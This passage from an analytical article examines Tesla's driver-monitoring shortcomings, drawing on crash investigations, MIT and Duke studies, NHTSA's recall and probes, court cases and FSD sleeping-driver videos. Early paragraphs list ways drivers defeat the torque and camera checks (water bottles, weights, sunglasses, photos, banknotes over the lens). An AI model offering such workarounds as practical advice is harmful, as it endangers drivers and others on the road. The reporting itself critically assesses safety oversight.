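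The method can trigger an alert when two hands rest evenly on the wheel, because their forces cancel out, and a weight hung on one side can be mistaken for a hand. At a Senate hearing in November 2019, Ed Markey complained that drivers could learn such tricks from YouTube and that lives should not depend on "a water bottle". He cited a news report of a driver who had slept for 14 miles on Autopilot, according to Claims Journal (2019). In April 2021, Consumer Reports engineers got a Tesla to drive with nobody in the driver's seat, and the car gave no warning, Carrier Management reported.

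Even when nobody is cheating, steering wheel torque doesn't measure where the driver is looking. Someone can hold the wheel while reading a phone. A driver who feels the wheel turn still has to look up to know which way to steer.

In May 2021 Tesla began using the camera above the rear-view mirror in some cars to check whether drivers were paying attention. The camera can detect closed eyes or a head bent over a phone, which is a large improvement on measuring steering-wheel torque alone. Keen Lab's Model S was too old to have this camera, which a software update can't add.

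Drivers have also found ways around the camera. According to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026), owners use sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. Electrek reported that some drape a folded banknote over the lens. A car could disable automated driving when its camera is covered. If it falls back on steering torque instead, drivers can fool it with a water bottle again.

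### Do drivers watch the road?

In April 2019, about two weeks after Keen Lab published, Lex Fridman, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked Elon Musk on a podcast about monitoring drivers. Musk replied that Autopilot was improving so fast that this would be "a moot point very soon". He argued that once a system is much safer than a person, a supervising person adds little and may make things worse. He said he would be shocked if human intervention did not reduce safety by 2020 at the latest.

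Musk is right that there is no point in monitoring a driver whom the car doesn't need as a supervisor, but he was badly wrong about when that would happen. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) noted that Tesla still said Autopilot and FSD both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. His argument also doesn't support Tesla's answer to Keen Lab, which relied on the driver to catch a mistake that Autopilot was making at the time.

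Fridman and his MIT colleagues had better evidence for Tesla. Their 2019 paper, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, covers about twenty Teslas fitted with cameras and data recorders. The cars were driven more than 320,000 miles, and Autopilot was on for about 35% of those miles. The team reviewed video of nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and found that drivers generally responded properly when a situation became tricky. The researchers called this "functional vigilance", meaning that drivers noticed and dealt with problems, whether or not they stared at the road the whole time.

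This is evidence that not everyone who turns on Autopilot stops paying attention. But the drivers had agreed to let researchers film them, which may have made them more careful, and the study was far too small to capture the rare lapses that kill people. They drove about 112,000 miles on Autopilot, while the United States had roughly one road death per 90 million miles at the time. At that rate, researchers would need about 800 times as many miles to expect a single death.

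In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT published an analysis of 290 occasions when drivers took over from Autopilot, comparing their glances before and after. With Autopilot on, drivers looked at the road less and took longer glances at things unrelated to driving.

The two findings are compatible, because owners may learn where Autopilot tends to fail, look away on the easy stretches and look up for the hard ones. Walter Huang had apparently done this on earlier drives past the gore at Mountain View, but the habit failed him on the day he was distracted. The habit works for familiar faults but is much less useful against fresh roadworks or stickers that someone laid overnight, because the driver has no reason to look up there.

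The NTSB found the same pattern of inattention in three crashes:

- **Williston, Florida, May 2016.** A Model S drove into a lorry crossing its path, killing the driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in all.
- **Culver City, California, January 2018.** A Model S hit a parked fire engine. In almost 14 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected hands for less than one minute. Nobody was hurt.
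- **Mountain View, California, March 2018.** Huang's Model X detected no hands in the last six seconds. The NTSB named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

The three crashes show how much inattention the torque check allowed. At Williston and Culver City, Autopilot kept running even though the drivers barely touched the wheel for most of that time. The crashes cannot show how common inattention is, because investigators pick crashes where something went wrong.

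Bauchwitz and Cummings, at Duke University, tested the alerts in March 2020 with funding from the US Department of Transportation. They used three 2018 Model 3s from a car-sharing service and made ten runs with each on a highway near Cary, North Carolina. On a closed track, they tested how the cars alerted a distracted driver to a lane shift like those at roadworks, how they helped a driver who was drifting out of the lane, and how they handed over control on sharp curves.

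The cars' computer vision was "extremely variable", and the researchers thought this explained some, but not all, of the delays in alerting a driver with no hands on the wheel. Even a single car was inconsistent, doing best on extreme curves while the driver ignored its requests and worst on apparently simpler tasks such as detecting that it was leaving its lane. The sample was small, with three cars and one test driver, and the software has changed since. But the stickers cause a car to leave its lane, and a distracted driver could not count on a prompt warning.

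### The regulators' answer

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In 2017, after investigating the Williston crash, it asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. The other five replied, but at the board's February 2020 meeting on the Mountain View crash, its chairman complained that Tesla still had not responded.

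The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can force a recall. It began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 and expanded the work in June 2022 under the number EA22-002. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency closed the case after analysing 956 reported crashes. It set aside 489 because it had too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

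| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

The 211 frontal crashes support Tesla's second premise, because an attentive driver could have done something, but they undermine its third, because the driver in the car did not do enough. The count can't show whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents, since NHTSA did not compare the crashes with the miles people drove on Autopilot without incident.

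NHTSA based its reasoning on "foreseeable misuse". Autopilot was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving that it encouraged drivers to trust it, while its checks on their attention were weak. Drivers therefore came to expect more of it than it could do, and some stopped supervising it. NHTSA found that such misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. On this view, a carmaker that can predict how drivers will neglect their duty has to design for it, not just warn against it. Tesla's reply to Keen Lab had addressed driver attention only as the driver's duty.

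On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with any version of Autopilot. It acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways or near traffic lights. The extra checks cover the kind of road where Keen Lab laid its stickers. As Teslarati reported, drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention would eventually lose Autosteer.

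By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is excellent, but it only measures installations. In April 2024, on the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. At least 20 cars had crashed after receiving it, according to Hawkins, in *Tesla vehicles kept crashing even after the Autopilot software updates, NHTSA says*. Drivers also had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could reverse it, according to F&I and Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024). That part is therefore a weak safeguard against careless drivers, because they can turn it off.

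### A jury divides the blame

On 25 April 2019, less than four weeks after Keen Lab published its research, a man driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida bent down to find his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and the driver 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla had argued that the driver alone was to blame because he was overriding Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The jury held the driver mostly responsible but did not accept that his duty removed Tesla's.

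In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law. The appeals court could therefore change the size of the award without revisiting the split of fault.

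Few other juries have decided such cases, because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled a suit over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire engine while on Autopilot in 2023, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential. The judge had earlier called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed.

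### Asleep under Full Self-Driving

The evidence so far concerns Autopilot. FSD handles much more of the driving, including traffic lights and turns, but needs the same supervision. In 2025 Tesla introduced a message, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," that appeared to invite tired drivers to use the system.

Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, warned Tesla that the feature might promote FSD to drivers who were unfit to supervise it and encourage them to rely on it too much. She asked whether Tesla still stood by its manuals, which require hands on the wheel and constant attention. She also cited a Tesla statement of 8 August 2025 that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

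On 9 September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, demanded action from the transportation secretary. NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from his office, lists the questions he wanted answered by 30 September. He asked how effective NHTSA considered the cabin camera, especially when the lens was obstructed or the driver wore sunglasses. His question suggests that the 2024 recall query had still not produced a public answer about Tesla's monitoring.

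Claims Journal reported that neither Tesla nor the regulators immediately responded to a request for comment. In November, Fadilpasic (2026) wrote in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* of dozens of dangerous instances in the United States and Canada.

Forty-three videos are very few for a system in about 3.2 million cars, and some could be staged, but most people who doze off at the wheel do not film it. The videos can't be used to estimate how many drivers fall asleep, but the genuine ones show that the monitoring can fail when a driver is asleep.

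Popa reports that one owner who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC News that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". This is the weak point in Musk's 2019 argument, because the number of crashes depends on both how often the system makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver fails to catch it. If the system makes half as many mistakes but drivers miss three times as large a share, crashes rise by half. Crashes fall only if the software improves faster than drivers' attention declines.

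Safety claims may speed up that decline, because someone who believes the car drives better than they do has less reason to keep watching it. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and said that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics. The office added that such claims may affect how drivers use FSD.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 after eighteen months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. Popa reported that by September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system themselves. The approval counts in Tesla's favour, since RDW checked the system against more than 400 requirements. But RDW has kept the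 assessment confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot see how well the driver monitoring performed.

### When the driver's intervention is the problem

In its 2019 response, Tesla treated the driver as responsible for correcting the car. In June 2026, a Model 3 in Katy, Texas, left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the driver told police he had been using the self-driving software. In preliminary findings on 15 July, the NTSB said he had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*.

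The finding supports the account of the crash that a Tesla executive had given the month before. It also casts some doubt on the general idea that a human override makes the car safe. Tesla had mentioned only the steering wheel and brakes to Keen Lab, but a driver can reach for the wrong control or use the right one badly. The 111 crashes in which drivers switched off Autosteer by accident are a more ordinary version of the same problem. The NTSB has not explained why the man in Katy pressed the pedal.

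Tesla now also runs cars in which nobody can take over the driving. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla plans to expand to other places. If stickers on the road led a Cybercab towards oncoming traffic, the car itself would have to detect the mistake.
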